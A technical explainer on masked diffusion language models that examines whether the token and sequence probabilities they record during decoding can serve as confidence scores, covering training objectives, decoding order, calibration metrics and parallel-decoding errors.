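# Sequence probabilities from masked diffusion language models as confidence signals

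## How masked diffusion models write, and what a confidence score is for

A masked diffusion model is a language model that writes by filling in blanks. It starts with a row of masked positions, predicts a token (a word or a piece of a word) for each, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats until no blanks are left. Most language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it. Diffusion is appealing mostly because it is fast, since one pass through the network can fill several positions at once. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, date the turning point to 2024, when small diffusion models began to match autoregressive ones in quality. Companies including Google and NVIDIA have since released large diffusion models.

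Masked diffusion models, like other language models, make things up. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, compared two of them with autoregressive models chosen to be as similar as possible. LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, answered 3.9% of short factual questions correctly, against 10.3% for LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar size and design. Dream, whose developers built it from the weights of the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B, answered 6.0% correctly, against 9.1% for Qwen. Guo and Tan tested pre-trained models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so these scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of a finished chatbot, but the autoregressive model did better in both pairs.

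A user who wants to know which outputs to distrust can ask the same question ten times and see whether the answers agree. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, object that this gives up the speed for which people choose diffusion. The signal that takes the least extra computation is the probability the model gave to its own words, which it has already computed. For autoregressive models this is a standard, if crude, confidence score. Before using it for masked diffusion, one has to ask whether the resulting number is a probability of the text at all. Two separate questions are whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones and whether its value matches how often the answers are right.

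### The autoregressive score

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. An autoregressive model gives the answer the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for all the answer tokens before position $i$. This is just the chain rule of probability, so it involves no approximation. Each factor is the model's next-token prediction, which it has to compute anyway in order to write.

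Scoring a text that already exists is just as easy. The standard network for these models, a causal Transformer, lets each position draw only on the positions to its left. Feed in the whole text and the output for token $i$ depends on exactly the tokens that precede it, so a single pass yields all $L$ factors at once. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models*, describe the same arrangement in training, where the model receives the true beginning of a text and has to predict the next token. Take logarithms, add them up, and the result is the exact log-probability that the model assigns to the text. (If the software samples at a lower temperature, which sharpens the distributions, the text comes out with a different probability from the one the model assigns.)

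The user wants to know whether the answer is correct, though, and even an exact probability of a text is only a rough guide to that. The most obvious problem is that the probability falls with length. If every token has probability 0.95, an answer of 20 tokens scores about 0.36 and an answer of 200 tokens about 0.000035, though nothing suggests that the longer one is worse. The usual fix is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. That removes the dependence on length but still gives every token the same weight. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* that when an answer reasons step by step, most tokens are there for grammar and flow and have little to do with the result. They would like to use the probability of the final answer summed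 over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, but that sum can't be computed in practice because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length.

Sequence probability can also mislead when an answer can be phrased in several ways. Suppose the right answer to a question has four natural phrasings, each with probability 0.15, while a wrong answer has one phrasing with probability 0.25. The right answer has a total probability of 0.60, but the wrong answer has the highest sequence probability. Semantic entropy, a method that Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing, which again requires running the model several times.

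The most fundamental limit is that a high token probability reflects what sounds plausible given the training data, not verified fact (*Certainty robustness*, 2026). A common misconception in a stock phrase can easily get a higher probability than an accurate sentence with an unusual word. Masked diffusion models share all of these problems with left-to-right models and also have their own.

### Filling in the blanks

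Take the prompt "Which sea does the Danube flow into?" and give a masked diffusion model six positions for its answer. At the start all six are masked. The model, which has learned to predict masked tokens from the visible ones, reads the prompt together with the six blanks and in one forward pass produces a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary for every blank. The software takes the top token at each position, commits the two with the highest probability, and leaves the others masked. To commit a token is to fix it, so that later steps treat it as given. A second pass then reads the prompt, the two committed tokens and the four remaining blanks, and so on. With invented probabilities, the run might go like this:

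| Denoising step | It | flows | into | the | Black | Sea | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 | Black, Sea |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.99 | – | – | into, the |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.95 | – | – | – | – | It, flows |

The model has produced six tokens in three passes, where an autoregressive model would have needed six passes. The probabilities for the remaining blanks rise with each step as more of the sentence becomes visible. A guess can also change before the software commits it. For example, the top token for the second position might have been "drains" at step 1 and "flows" at step 2.

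The run produces six probabilities, one for each token when it was committed. These are not the factors in the autoregressive formula, so multiplying them does not give the sequence probability that the formula defines. "Black" got its 0.91 when everything to its left was blank, whereas the formula uses the probability of "Black" after "It flows into the". Vazhentsev and colleagues note that masked diffusion models in general do not use the left-to-right factorisation, so the next-token probabilities that the standard scores require are not directly available. The model also committed "Black" and "Sea" in the same step, so it chose each without conditioning on the other.

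Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who introduced LLaDA in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the loop the other way round. At each step, their software fills in every blank and then masks the lowest-probability positions again, a rule they call low-confidence remasking. It gives tokens from earlier steps a confidence of 1 so that they stay in place, and the effect is the same as committing the most confident predictions. The researchers note that the theory behind the model calls for choosing the positions to remask purely at random, but they choose by confidence because it produces better text. Kuleshov and colleagues find confidence-based rules of this kind in every open-source diffusion model.

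Models differ in how they measure which position is "most confident". LLaDA uses the probability of the top token. Dream, in the setting that Guo and Tan used, uses entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads over the vocabulary, and commits tokens where entropy is lowest. The choice of measure affects the decoding order, the order in which positions get their tokens. Guo and Tan observed that LLaDA writes mostly from left to right, although its decoding method doesn't require this, while Dream jumps around much more.

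The user also has to fix the number of positions in advance. If the answer is shorter than that, LLaDA fills the remaining positions with end-of-text tokens, which the software removes afterwards. Those tokens have probabilities too, so an average that included them would partly measure how easily the model predicts padding.

### Blocks, thresholds and re-masking

The model usually writes a long answer in blocks, from left to right, running the fill-in loop inside each block. The LLaDA paper calls this semi-autoregressive. It lets the software reuse stored computations for the prompt and the finished blocks, and it allows answers of any length. LLaDA typically uses blocks of 32 tokens, and blocks of one token would make this ordinary autoregressive writing.

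The other common change is in how many tokens the software commits per step, which was always two in the example. Fast-dLLM, an add-on that speeds up LLaDA and Dream without retraining them, uses a threshold instead. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026), the software commits every token in the current block whose probability reaches the threshold. If none does, it commits the most probable one so that the process cannot stall. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual threshold as 0.9. With that threshold, the Danube sentence takes a fourth step, because "It" has a probability of only 0.81 in the third. A variant raises the threshold as more tokens are committed at once. It commits the largest number $K$ of tokens for which $(K+1)(1 - c_{(K)})$ stays below a preset limit, where $c_{(K)}$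 is the $K$-th highest probability.

The same probabilities that determine what the model writes are later meant to indicate whether to believe it. With a threshold of 0.9, every token except the forced ones is recorded with a probability between 0.9 and 1, whether the answer is good or bad. Changing the threshold can also change the answers. *Test-Time Scaling for Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Aware Remasking* (2026) reports that raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 improved Dream's single-attempt performance from roughly 20% to roughly 30%, while LLaDA's stayed stable. A confidence result for Dream therefore depends on the decoder setting as well as the model.

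In the plain loop a committed token is never changed. Guo and Tan blame this for part of the extra hallucination they found, because the rest of the text has to conform to any early error. Re-masking in the stronger sense tries to fix this by turning some committed tokens back into blanks, so that the model predicts them again with more of the text in view. LLaDA's "low-confidence remasking" never does this, despite its name. On MAUVE, an automatic measure of text quality on which higher is better, Kuleshov and colleagues report 0.04 for plain masked diffusion and 0.76 for autoregressive writing. With re-masking, the score was 0.40 at 1,024 steps and 0.66 at 4,096. Re-masking also means that a record of probabilities can contain several commitments for one position, and Vazhentsev and colleagues use the last one.

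### The models behind the evidence

Most of what researchers know about these scores comes from a handful of models with downloadable weights. Nie and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, trained LLaDA, the reference case, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its general benchmark results are close to those of LLaMA-3-8B, so LLaMA is the usual autoregressive model for comparison. LLaDA-1.5 is a later instruction-tuned version. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the finished weights of Qwen2.5-7B and continued training with the masked objective on 580 billion tokens. Dream and Qwen therefore share much of their training, which makes a difference between their confidence scores easier to attribute to how they generate text, although the extra training could also explain it. ReFusion is another instruction-tuned masked diffusion model, which Vazhentsev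 and colleagues tested alongside LLaDA-1.5 and Dream. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe the largest of these models, which they scaled up to 100 billion parameters.

*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) has since introduced iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that beats both LLaDA and Dream on average, and NVIDIA's Nemotron diffusion models now reach 35 billion parameters. A Nemotron model can also write autoregressively from the same weights, which should make it a better test bed than any pair of separate models. Inception offers a commercial model, Mercury 2. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Mercury and Google's Gemini Diffusion are available only through their makers' interfaces. Outsiders can compute a sequence score for such models only if the interface returns token probabilities, whereas with downloadable weights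 they can read every distribution.

DiffusionGemma, which Google released with open weights in 2026, needs separate handling because it is a uniform diffusion model rather than a masked one and has no mask token. It starts from a canvas of 256 positions filled with random tokens from the vocabulary. At each step it reads the entire canvas, keeps the predictions with low entropy, and replaces the other tokens with new random ones. Every token remains open to revision until the text is finished, which takes about a dozen steps on average. One can still record the probability of each token as it settles. However, scores that hide part of a finished text and have the model restore it require a mask token, so Vazhentsev and colleagues had to drop their scores of that type for this model.

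### Grading a score

Suppose, then, that somebody has a number for each answer and also knows which answers were right. Three measures recur in the literature.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

PRR, the prediction rejection ratio, also depends only on order, but it imitates a use. Discard the answers with the lowest scores, a few more at a time, and plot the average quality of those that remain. If $A$ is the area under that curve, then

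$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

where the subscripts say whether one discards by score, at random, or in the best possible order. A value of 0 means that the score is no better than discarding at random, 1 means that no order could do better, and negative values do occur. Vazhentsev and colleagues stop the curve at 50%, since few users would throw away more than half of their outputs. They prefer PRR to AUROC partly because it works with graded quality: a translation can be somewhat good, and AUROC needs a yes or a no.

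ECE, the expected calibration error, is about the values themselves. Sort the answers into bins by score (15 bins of equal width is a common choice), and in each bin compare the average score with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

with $n_b$ of the $n$ answers in bin $b$. Zero is ideal. If answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value, the score is calibrated and one can read it as a chance of being right.

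Scores can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. In a small example, a model gives ten answers, four right and six wrong. The right ones score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and the wrong ones score 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. Each of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is in the correct order, so AUROC is 1. PRR is also 1. Discarding the lower-scoring half, for example, raises accuracy among the rest from 40% to 80%, the most that any order could achieve. But the scores can't be read as probabilities of being right, because they average 0.945 while accuracy is only 0.40. They are too high in every bin, so ECE equals the difference, 0.545.

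Raising the score of the lowest-scored wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.995 puts a mistake at the top of the list. Four of the 24 pairs are then in the wrong order and AUROC drops to 0.83, but ECE barely changes, from 0.545 to about 0.555. Giving all ten answers a score of 0.40 instead lowers ECE to zero, but makes the score useless for choosing among them.

Real models show both patterns. Li, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *The Confidence Paradox*, found that LLaDA's confidence on mathematics problems was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 31.2%, but separated right answers from wrong ones well. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, gave LLaDA 400 school-level maths problems with swapped letters in the text. Its confidence did poorly on both measures, with an ECE of 0.610 and an AUROC of 0.575. Temperature scaling, which uses a single fitted number to flatten overconfident scores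 without changing their order, reduced ECE to 0.133 and left AUROC at 0.575. The best-calibrated score in their comparison came from a detector of typing errors in the question. It had an ECE of 0.012, but its AUROC was 0.533, barely better than chance. Giving every answer a score of 0.372, the model's accuracy on those problems, would have produced a perfect ECE.

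## What training makes the probabilities mean

The training loss of a masked diffusion model, averaged over random maskings, is a sequence-level quantity because it bounds the log-probability of the whole text. But the numbers that are easiest to read off the model, such as the token probabilities from one forward pass, are only inputs to that average, and training does not make their product a probability of the text. The common statement that these models "are not trained to provide sequence-level probabilities" is therefore half right. Vazhentsev and colleagues argue more carefully that, because training optimises a lower bound, the resulting probabilities are unreliable estimates of sequence likelihood. Whether that is fair depends on how loose the bound is and which probabilities are meant.

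### The loss

Take a prompt $x$ and a training answer $y$ of $L$ tokens. (In pre-training there is no prompt, and the whole text plays the part of $y$.) The training software draws a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, masks each answer token independently with probability $t$, and has the network predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Write $z$ for the partly masked answer. The loss is

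$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,z}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \text{ masked in } z} \log p(y_i \mid z, x)\right].$$

The factor $1/t$ corrects for how often a token is masked. At a masking rate of 0.1, a given token is masked only a tenth of the time, so the factor multiplies its log-probability by ten when it is. Each token therefore has the same average weight at every masking rate.

BERT, Google's 2018 language model, was also trained to predict hidden words. The main difference, as Kuleshov and colleagues explain, is that masked diffusion randomises the masking rate. BERT was trained at one fixed rate, so it had little training on texts with nearly every word hidden, and its loss does not bound the probability of a whole text.

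The training loss sums only over masked positions. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that copies each visible token to its output, where it contributes $\log 1 = 0$. Other networks output a distribution at visible positions, but the loss ignores it. Training therefore gives no meaning to the probability of a visible token, which matters for the re-reading score, a candidate confidence signal discussed later.

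### From random maskings to random orders

To see what the loss has to do with the probability of a text, suppose the software writes the answer one token at a time, in an order $\sigma$ that it draws at random from all $L!$ possible orders. The chain rule works in any order, so the probability of writing $y$ in the order $\sigma$ is

$$p(y \mid \sigma) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} p\bigl(y_{\sigma(k)} \mid y_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, y_{\sigma(k-1)}\bigr),$$

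leaving out the prompt to keep the formula short. The probability that this procedure produces $y$ at all is the average of $p(y \mid \sigma)$ over the orders. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log p(y) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\, p(y \mid \sigma) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma} \log p(y \mid \sigma).$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It remains to show that it equals the loss with the sign reversed.

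Stop the writing at the moment when $\ell$ tokens are still hidden. Because the order is random, every set of $\ell$ positions is equally likely to be the hidden set, and each position in it is equally likely to come next. The expected log-probability of the next token is therefore just the average over the hidden tokens, and adding up the steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma} \log p(y \mid \sigma) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_{|H|=\ell}\left[\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i \in H} \log p(y_i \mid y_{\text{visible}})\right],$$

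where $H$ is a random hidden set of size $\ell$. There are $\binom{L}{\ell}$ such sets, so each one has the weight $1/\bigl(\ell\binom{L}{\ell}\bigr)$. Now go back to the training loss. At masking rate $t$ a particular set of $\ell$ positions comes up with probability $t^{\ell}(1-t)^{L-\ell}$. Multiplying by $1/t$ and integrating over all rates gives

$$\int_0^1 t^{\ell-1}(1-t)^{L-\ell}\,dt = \frac{1}{\ell\binom{L}{\ell}},$$

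which is the same weight. The loss is exactly minus the ELBO.

This number is a lower bound on the log-probability of the text under a model that writes one token at a time in random order. It also exactly equals the text's log-probability under a given decoding order, averaged over all orders.

*Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (Hoogeboom, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2021) derived the link between orders and maskings in much this way, starting from an objective that Uria and colleagues proposed in 2014 for models that generate in any order. The paper describes the result as training a collection of BERTs, one for each possible number of hidden tokens. In 2024 three groups derived the simple form of the loss by starting from diffusion. Sahoo and colleagues divided the gradual masking of a text into small steps, showed that each step adds a weighted prediction loss, and let the number of steps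 go to infinity, which makes the bound as tight as this construction allows. *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024) separately did the same. Both groups also found that the bound does not depend on how quickly the masking proceeds.

Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) gave the third derivation in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, starting from an older diffusion loss based on ratios of probabilities. They proved this loss equivalent to three others, including the average over orders, and then trained a small model with each of the four. Such models are usually compared by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where lower is better. The four models scored between 38.3 and 40.0 on the WikiText2 test set, so the equivalence holds reasonably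 well in practice.

### What training does not cover

Training therefore optimises the average over random maskings, which is a property of the whole text. A single forward pass supplies one random term of that average. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that a token's share of the ELBO cannot stand in for the total either, because only the total is a bound and the share has no formal interpretation as a conditional probability.

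That team also trained a model on Sudoku puzzles with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and gets rewards for good ones. This method needs a measure of how probable the model finds each answer, and the team compared four. Two used the token probabilities from a single pass with the answer masked, and the model failed to learn effectively with either. With each token's share of the ELBO, the model learned for a while and then collapsed. It learned fastest and ended with the highest reward when the measure was the ELBO of the whole answer, which raised LLaDA's average Sudoku score from 15.7 to 86.0. The experiment supports treating the ELBO, but not the product of the one-pass probabilities, as a quantity of the whole sequence, though a good training signal need not be a good confidence score.

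### A perfect model and two cities

A tiny example separates these numbers. Imagine a language with exactly two texts, "New York" and "Los Angeles", each with probability 0.5, and a model that has learned it perfectly. Each text has two tokens. There are four natural ways to get a number for "New York":

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fill one token at a time and multiply | 0.5 |
| Multiply both probabilities from one fully masked pass | 0.25 |
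| Average over random maskings (the ELBO) | log 0.5, i.e. 0.5 |
| Re-read the finished text | 1 |

Filling in one token at a time gives the correct sequence probability. "New" has probability 0.5 when both positions are blank, and "York" has probability 1 once "New" is in place, so the product is 0.5. Starting with "York" gives the same result.

In the fully masked pass, the model predicts each position without knowing the other token. It correctly gives "New" 0.5 and "York" 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.25. This product is a valid probability, but for a different procedure, which draws both tokens independently and would also write "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) notes more generally that BERT-style models do, strictly speaking, define a joint distribution over the hidden tokens, but one that treats them as independent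 given the visible text, which is clearly false for language.

When one token is hidden, the other reveals it, so the log-probability is $\log 1 = 0$, which overstates the probability of the text. When both are hidden, the two log-probabilities add up to $2\log 0.5$, which understates it. Training gives these two levels of masking equal weight after correcting for how many tokens are hidden, so the ELBO is the average of the two values, which is the correct log-probability, $\log 0.5$.

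Re-reading "New York" gives a probability of 1 because a perfect model with both words in its input assigns each a probability of 1. Re-reading "Los Angeles" would also give 1.

In this example the bound is exact, as it would be for any perfect model. Under the true distribution, the chain rule gives a text the same probability in every order, so all the values of $p(y \mid \sigma)$ are equal and the average of their logarithms equals the logarithm of their average. Any slack in the ELBO comes from the model assigning the text different probabilities in different orders.

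### When the orders disagree

Real models do give different answers in different orders. Suppose an imperfect model scores a two-token text as follows:

| Order | First token filled | Second token filled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Right to left | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

No single probability distribution over texts could produce these four numbers, because the two products would have to be equal. The average of the products is 0.335. The ELBO averages their logarithms, and exponentiating that average gives $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.27} \approx 0.329$, which is slightly lower because of Jensen's inequality. When the products differ only slightly, the gap between the log-probability and the ELBO is roughly half the variance of the log-probability across orders. Here both are about 0.019.

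The model's probability for the text depends on the order in which the software writes it. The probability is exactly 0.40 if the software always writes from left to right, 0.27 if it always writes from right to left, and 0.335 if a coin flip decides between the two. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that one trained network defines a family of distributions, one for each rule for choosing positions. The ELBO bounds the text's probability under the rule that chooses positions at random, which hardly anyone uses, because the open models choose by confidence instead.

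An autoregressive model avoids this problem because it outputs only as many probabilities as it needs to define a distribution over texts. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains this by counting. With two positions and two possible words, there are four texts, and three numbers fix their probabilities because all four must sum to 1. A left-to-right model outputs three numbers, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model outputs six, two when both positions are masked and four when only one is. Its design doesn't force those six numbers to be consistent with a single distribution over the four texts. With realistic vocabularies and text lengths, a masked model outputs vastly more numbers than a distribution needs.

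Predicting the same words in different orders can give very different probabilities for the same text. *CONTESTS* (2024), which sets out a framework for testing whether the orders agree, has a made-up example in which one order gives a two-word text a probability of 0.81 and the other gives it 0.01. It also shows that the orders cannot conflict if a masked model gets all its probabilities from counts of the same word sequences, so hiding words does not by itself cause disagreement. A neural network has to learn to approximate all these probabilities at once, and the orders can disagree because its errors need not match.

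### How large the disagreement is

Early work on BERT-style models mostly showed that their predictions can be inconsistent with each other and tried to fix this. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* looked at pairs of hidden words, a case small enough to compute a joint distribution exactly. For each pair, the researchers constructed a distribution whose predictions were consistent with each other and close to the model's. These predictions occasionally had lower perplexity than the originals, which suggests that the inconsistency is partly ordinary prediction error and that removing it can slightly improve a model's predictions.

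Two studies help explain why some orders would fare worse than others. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) describes models that each learned text in one fixed order. The further that order was from left to right, the worse the likelihood. This means that some orders are harder to learn, but it doesn't measure disagreement inside one network, since the models were separate. A masked diffusion model has to learn all the orders with one set of weights, and *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) suggests that many of them may be uninformative or act as noise.

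*Temperature Scaling in Discrete Sequence (Language) Models* (Scheufele, Blohm and Garg, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much a text's probability depends on the order in which its tokens are scored. The paper reports scores for the same texts in many orders from BD3LM, a small model that writes in blocks and can fill each block in any order. With the token distributions slightly sharpened (a temperature of 0.8), a text's log-probability had a variance of about 70 across orders. The standard deviation was therefore 8.4, so two orders one standard deviation apart give the text probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 4,000. Stronger sharpening, done by simply lowering each token's temperature, raised the variance to 624.

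These differences matter less for a confidence score than they seem to, because most scores average over tokens, and a difference of 8.4 on a text of 1,000 tokens is less than 0.01 per token. Sharpening also exaggerates differences between orders, so the unsharpened model probably has a smaller spread. However, BD3LM allows fewer orders than LLaDA, because its orders can differ only inside small blocks.

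Turok and colleagues measured how much the choice of order matters for LLaDA itself. They took existing texts, filled in the true tokens one at a time, most confident position first within blocks of 32, and added up the log-probabilities. This gives the exact probability of a text under that way of writing. The perplexities compare with the ELBO and with LLaMA-3-8B as follows:

| Test set | LLaDA, from the ELBO | LLaDA, confidence order | LLaMA-3-8B |
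|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | at most 15.29 | 14.50 | 7.94 |
| Lambada | at most 39.04 | 36.00 | 32.40 |
| AG News | at most 85.17 | 78.91 | 41.29 |

The two LLaDA columns differ by 0.05 to 0.08 in log-probability per token. This is small compared with the gap to LLaMA on two of the three test sets, but over a 200-token answer, even 0.05 per token changes the probability of the text by a factor of more than 20,000.

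Researchers disagree about how tight the ELBO is. Turok and colleagues call it a loose bound. The team behind the Sudoku experiment calls it tight in practice, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, call its bias negligible for a well-trained model. Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify which probability the ELBO is meant to approximate. The ELBO bounds the probability under random order, but the LLaDA figures in the table compare it with the probability under confidence order. Those figures therefore combine the slack in the bound with the effect of changing the order, and they do not show how far the ELBO is from the probability it bounds.

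Measuring that distance for a large model is very hard because it requires a sum over roughly $L!$ orders, which *See Every Block Once* (2026) calls computationally prohibitive. An answer of only 20 tokens has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. Scheufele and colleagues found a shortcut for models that write in blocks. Different orders pass through the same partly filled blocks, so it is enough to handle each one once. The number of partly filled blocks still doubles with every token added to the block, from 16 for a block of 4 tokens to over four billion for one of LLaDA's usual 32-token blocks.

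Masked diffusion language models are trained on a sequence-level quantity, the ELBO, so the statement that they are not trained to provide sequence-level probabilities needs qualifying. The ELBO is probably a decent estimate per token, but it is less trustworthy as the probability of a particular long answer. It also assumes an order of generating tokens that the user's software does not follow.

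### No term for truth

If all of this were fixed and a masked diffusion model could report the exact probability of any text, it would match what an autoregressive model can already do. An autoregressive model's loss is also the negative log-probability of the training text, but it is exact. Networks evidently learn much of the same thing from the two losses. In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained single networks on a weighted sum of both, changing only the input and which positions each token could draw on. Some networks spent as little as 1/256 of their training on the masked loss, and they still did better on masked evaluation than networks trained only on that loss.

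Neither loss depends on whether a text is true. Suppose 1,000 training passages complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", 900 of them with "Canberra" and 100 with "Sydney". If $q$ is the probability the model assigns to "Canberra", the average loss is $-(0.9 \log q + 0.1 \log(1-q))$, which is lowest at $q = 0.9$. A model that minimizes this loss therefore assigns "Sydney" a probability of 0.1. If the counts were reversed, it would assign "Sydney" 0.9.

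Kuleshov and colleagues describe instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, as training with the same diffusion loss on example requests and answers. LLaDA used 4.5 million such pairs. After this stage, the probability of an answer reflects how the people or models that wrote the examples would have replied. If the examples rarely contain "I don't know", the model learns to give that reply a low probability even when it would be the honest one.

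Preference training and other reinforcement learning deliberately break the match between the model's probabilities and the data. In the standard set-up, as Zhu and colleagues present it, training maximises a reward minus $\beta$ times the model's distance from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned one. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The reward can be a rating that imitates human preferences or, as in mathematics, a check of correctness. Checking correctness does bring truth into the training, but the probability of an answer is still not its chance of being right.

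Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions, and answer A is correct for 60% of them and answer B for 40%. Training with a likelihood loss on correct answers would lead to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which are perfectly calibrated. If we then train that calibrated model with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the average rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A therefore gains a factor of $\exp(0.2/0.1) \approx 7.4$ over B, and its probability rises to 0.92. The model still ranks A above B but is no longer calibrated, because A is still correct only 60% of the time. With no penalty for leaving the reference model, the probability of A would rise to 1, because always choosing the likelier answer earns the most reward.

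LLaDA-1.5 went through a version of this called direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The original method uses exact log-probabilities. Zhu and colleagues replaced them with ELBOs, written $B$ for the model in training and $B_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, and trained on 350,000 pairs to increase

$$\beta\bigl[B(y_w) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\bigr] - \beta\bigl[B(y_l) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\bigr].$$

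The resulting model scored 4.7 points higher than LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the objective depends only on differences between scores, so it trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one and largely doesn't constrain how high either one scores. If the ELBO of the preferred answer falls from −20 to −30 while that of the rejected answer falls from −20 to −50, the objective improves, even though the bound on the preferred answer's probability is about 22,000 times lower.

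## What parallel decoding does to the probability of an output

The ELBO used in training bounds the likelihood of text under a procedure that fills one position at a time in random order. Decoders used in practice commit several tokens per step, starting with the positions where the model is most confident. Some turn committed tokens back into masks, and most take the top token at each position instead of sampling. The text therefore comes from a different procedure, and each of these differences changes what a recorded probability means.

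### Independent choices within a step

In the two-city example, software that draws both tokens in the same step writes "New Angeles" a quarter of the time, even with a perfect model. The model would give "Angeles" a probability of 0 if "New" were already in the first position, but the software fills the second position before the model can take the first token into account.

*Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a two-word poker hand. A model that fills in both words at once can mix "high card" with "full house" and write "high house". The paper identifies these broken dependencies between words as the main reason quality drops when a model writes many tokens in parallel.

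Suppose the software commits $n$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ in one step, with $E$ standing for everything visible at that point. The recorded probabilities multiply to

$$q(z \mid E) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(z_j \mid E),$$

while the joint probability of the tokens is

$$p(z \mid E) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(z_j \mid z_1, \dots, z_{j-1}, E).$$

These can be far apart. Take eight tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, which multiply to 0.43. Every position has a 0.1 chance of holding some other token. If those eight alternatives never occur together, they use up 0.8 of the total probability and leave only 0.20 for the eight chosen tokens. If they always occur together, the eight tokens stand or fall as one and their joint probability is 0.90. In general, with confidences $c_1, \dots, c_n$,

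$$\max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_j c_j - (n-1)\Bigr) \;\le\; p(z \mid E) \;\le\; \min_j c_j .$$

These are the Fréchet bounds. Kasa, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *Fast-dLLM++* that the individual confidences alone cannot guarantee a tighter lower bound. That would require knowing how the tokens depend on each other, which a single forward pass does not provide.

Averaging over tokens makes the range look smaller. With a recorded average of 0.90 per token, the true value could be between 0.82 and 0.99. The range itself shrinks as confidence rises. Eight tokens at 0.99 multiply to 0.923, and their joint probability must lie between 0.92 and 0.99. The independence error therefore matters mostly when the software commits low-confidence tokens.

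This error is a problem for a confidence score because it lowers the probability of a valid output and raises that of an impossible one. "New York" gets 0.25 instead of 0.5, and "New Angeles" gets 0.25 instead of 0. Averaged over texts drawn from the true joint distribution, the logarithm of the product is never above the logarithm of the joint probability. The average gap is the total correlation of the tokens, which is zero only if they are independent and is $\log 2$ for the two cities. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing Decoding Paths in Masked Diffusion Models by Quantifying Uncertainty* that the sum of the entropies at the masked positions is likewise only an upper bound on their joint entropy. For the cities, the sum is $2\log 2$ and the joint entropy is $\log 2$.

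### When parallel choices match one-at-a-time choices

Even if the probability is off, the software may still choose the right tokens. Wu and colleagues give a condition for this. Suppose each of the $n$ top tokens has a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. If

$$(n+1)\,\varepsilon \le 1,$$

then the top tokens taken together are also the most probable combination under the joint distribution.

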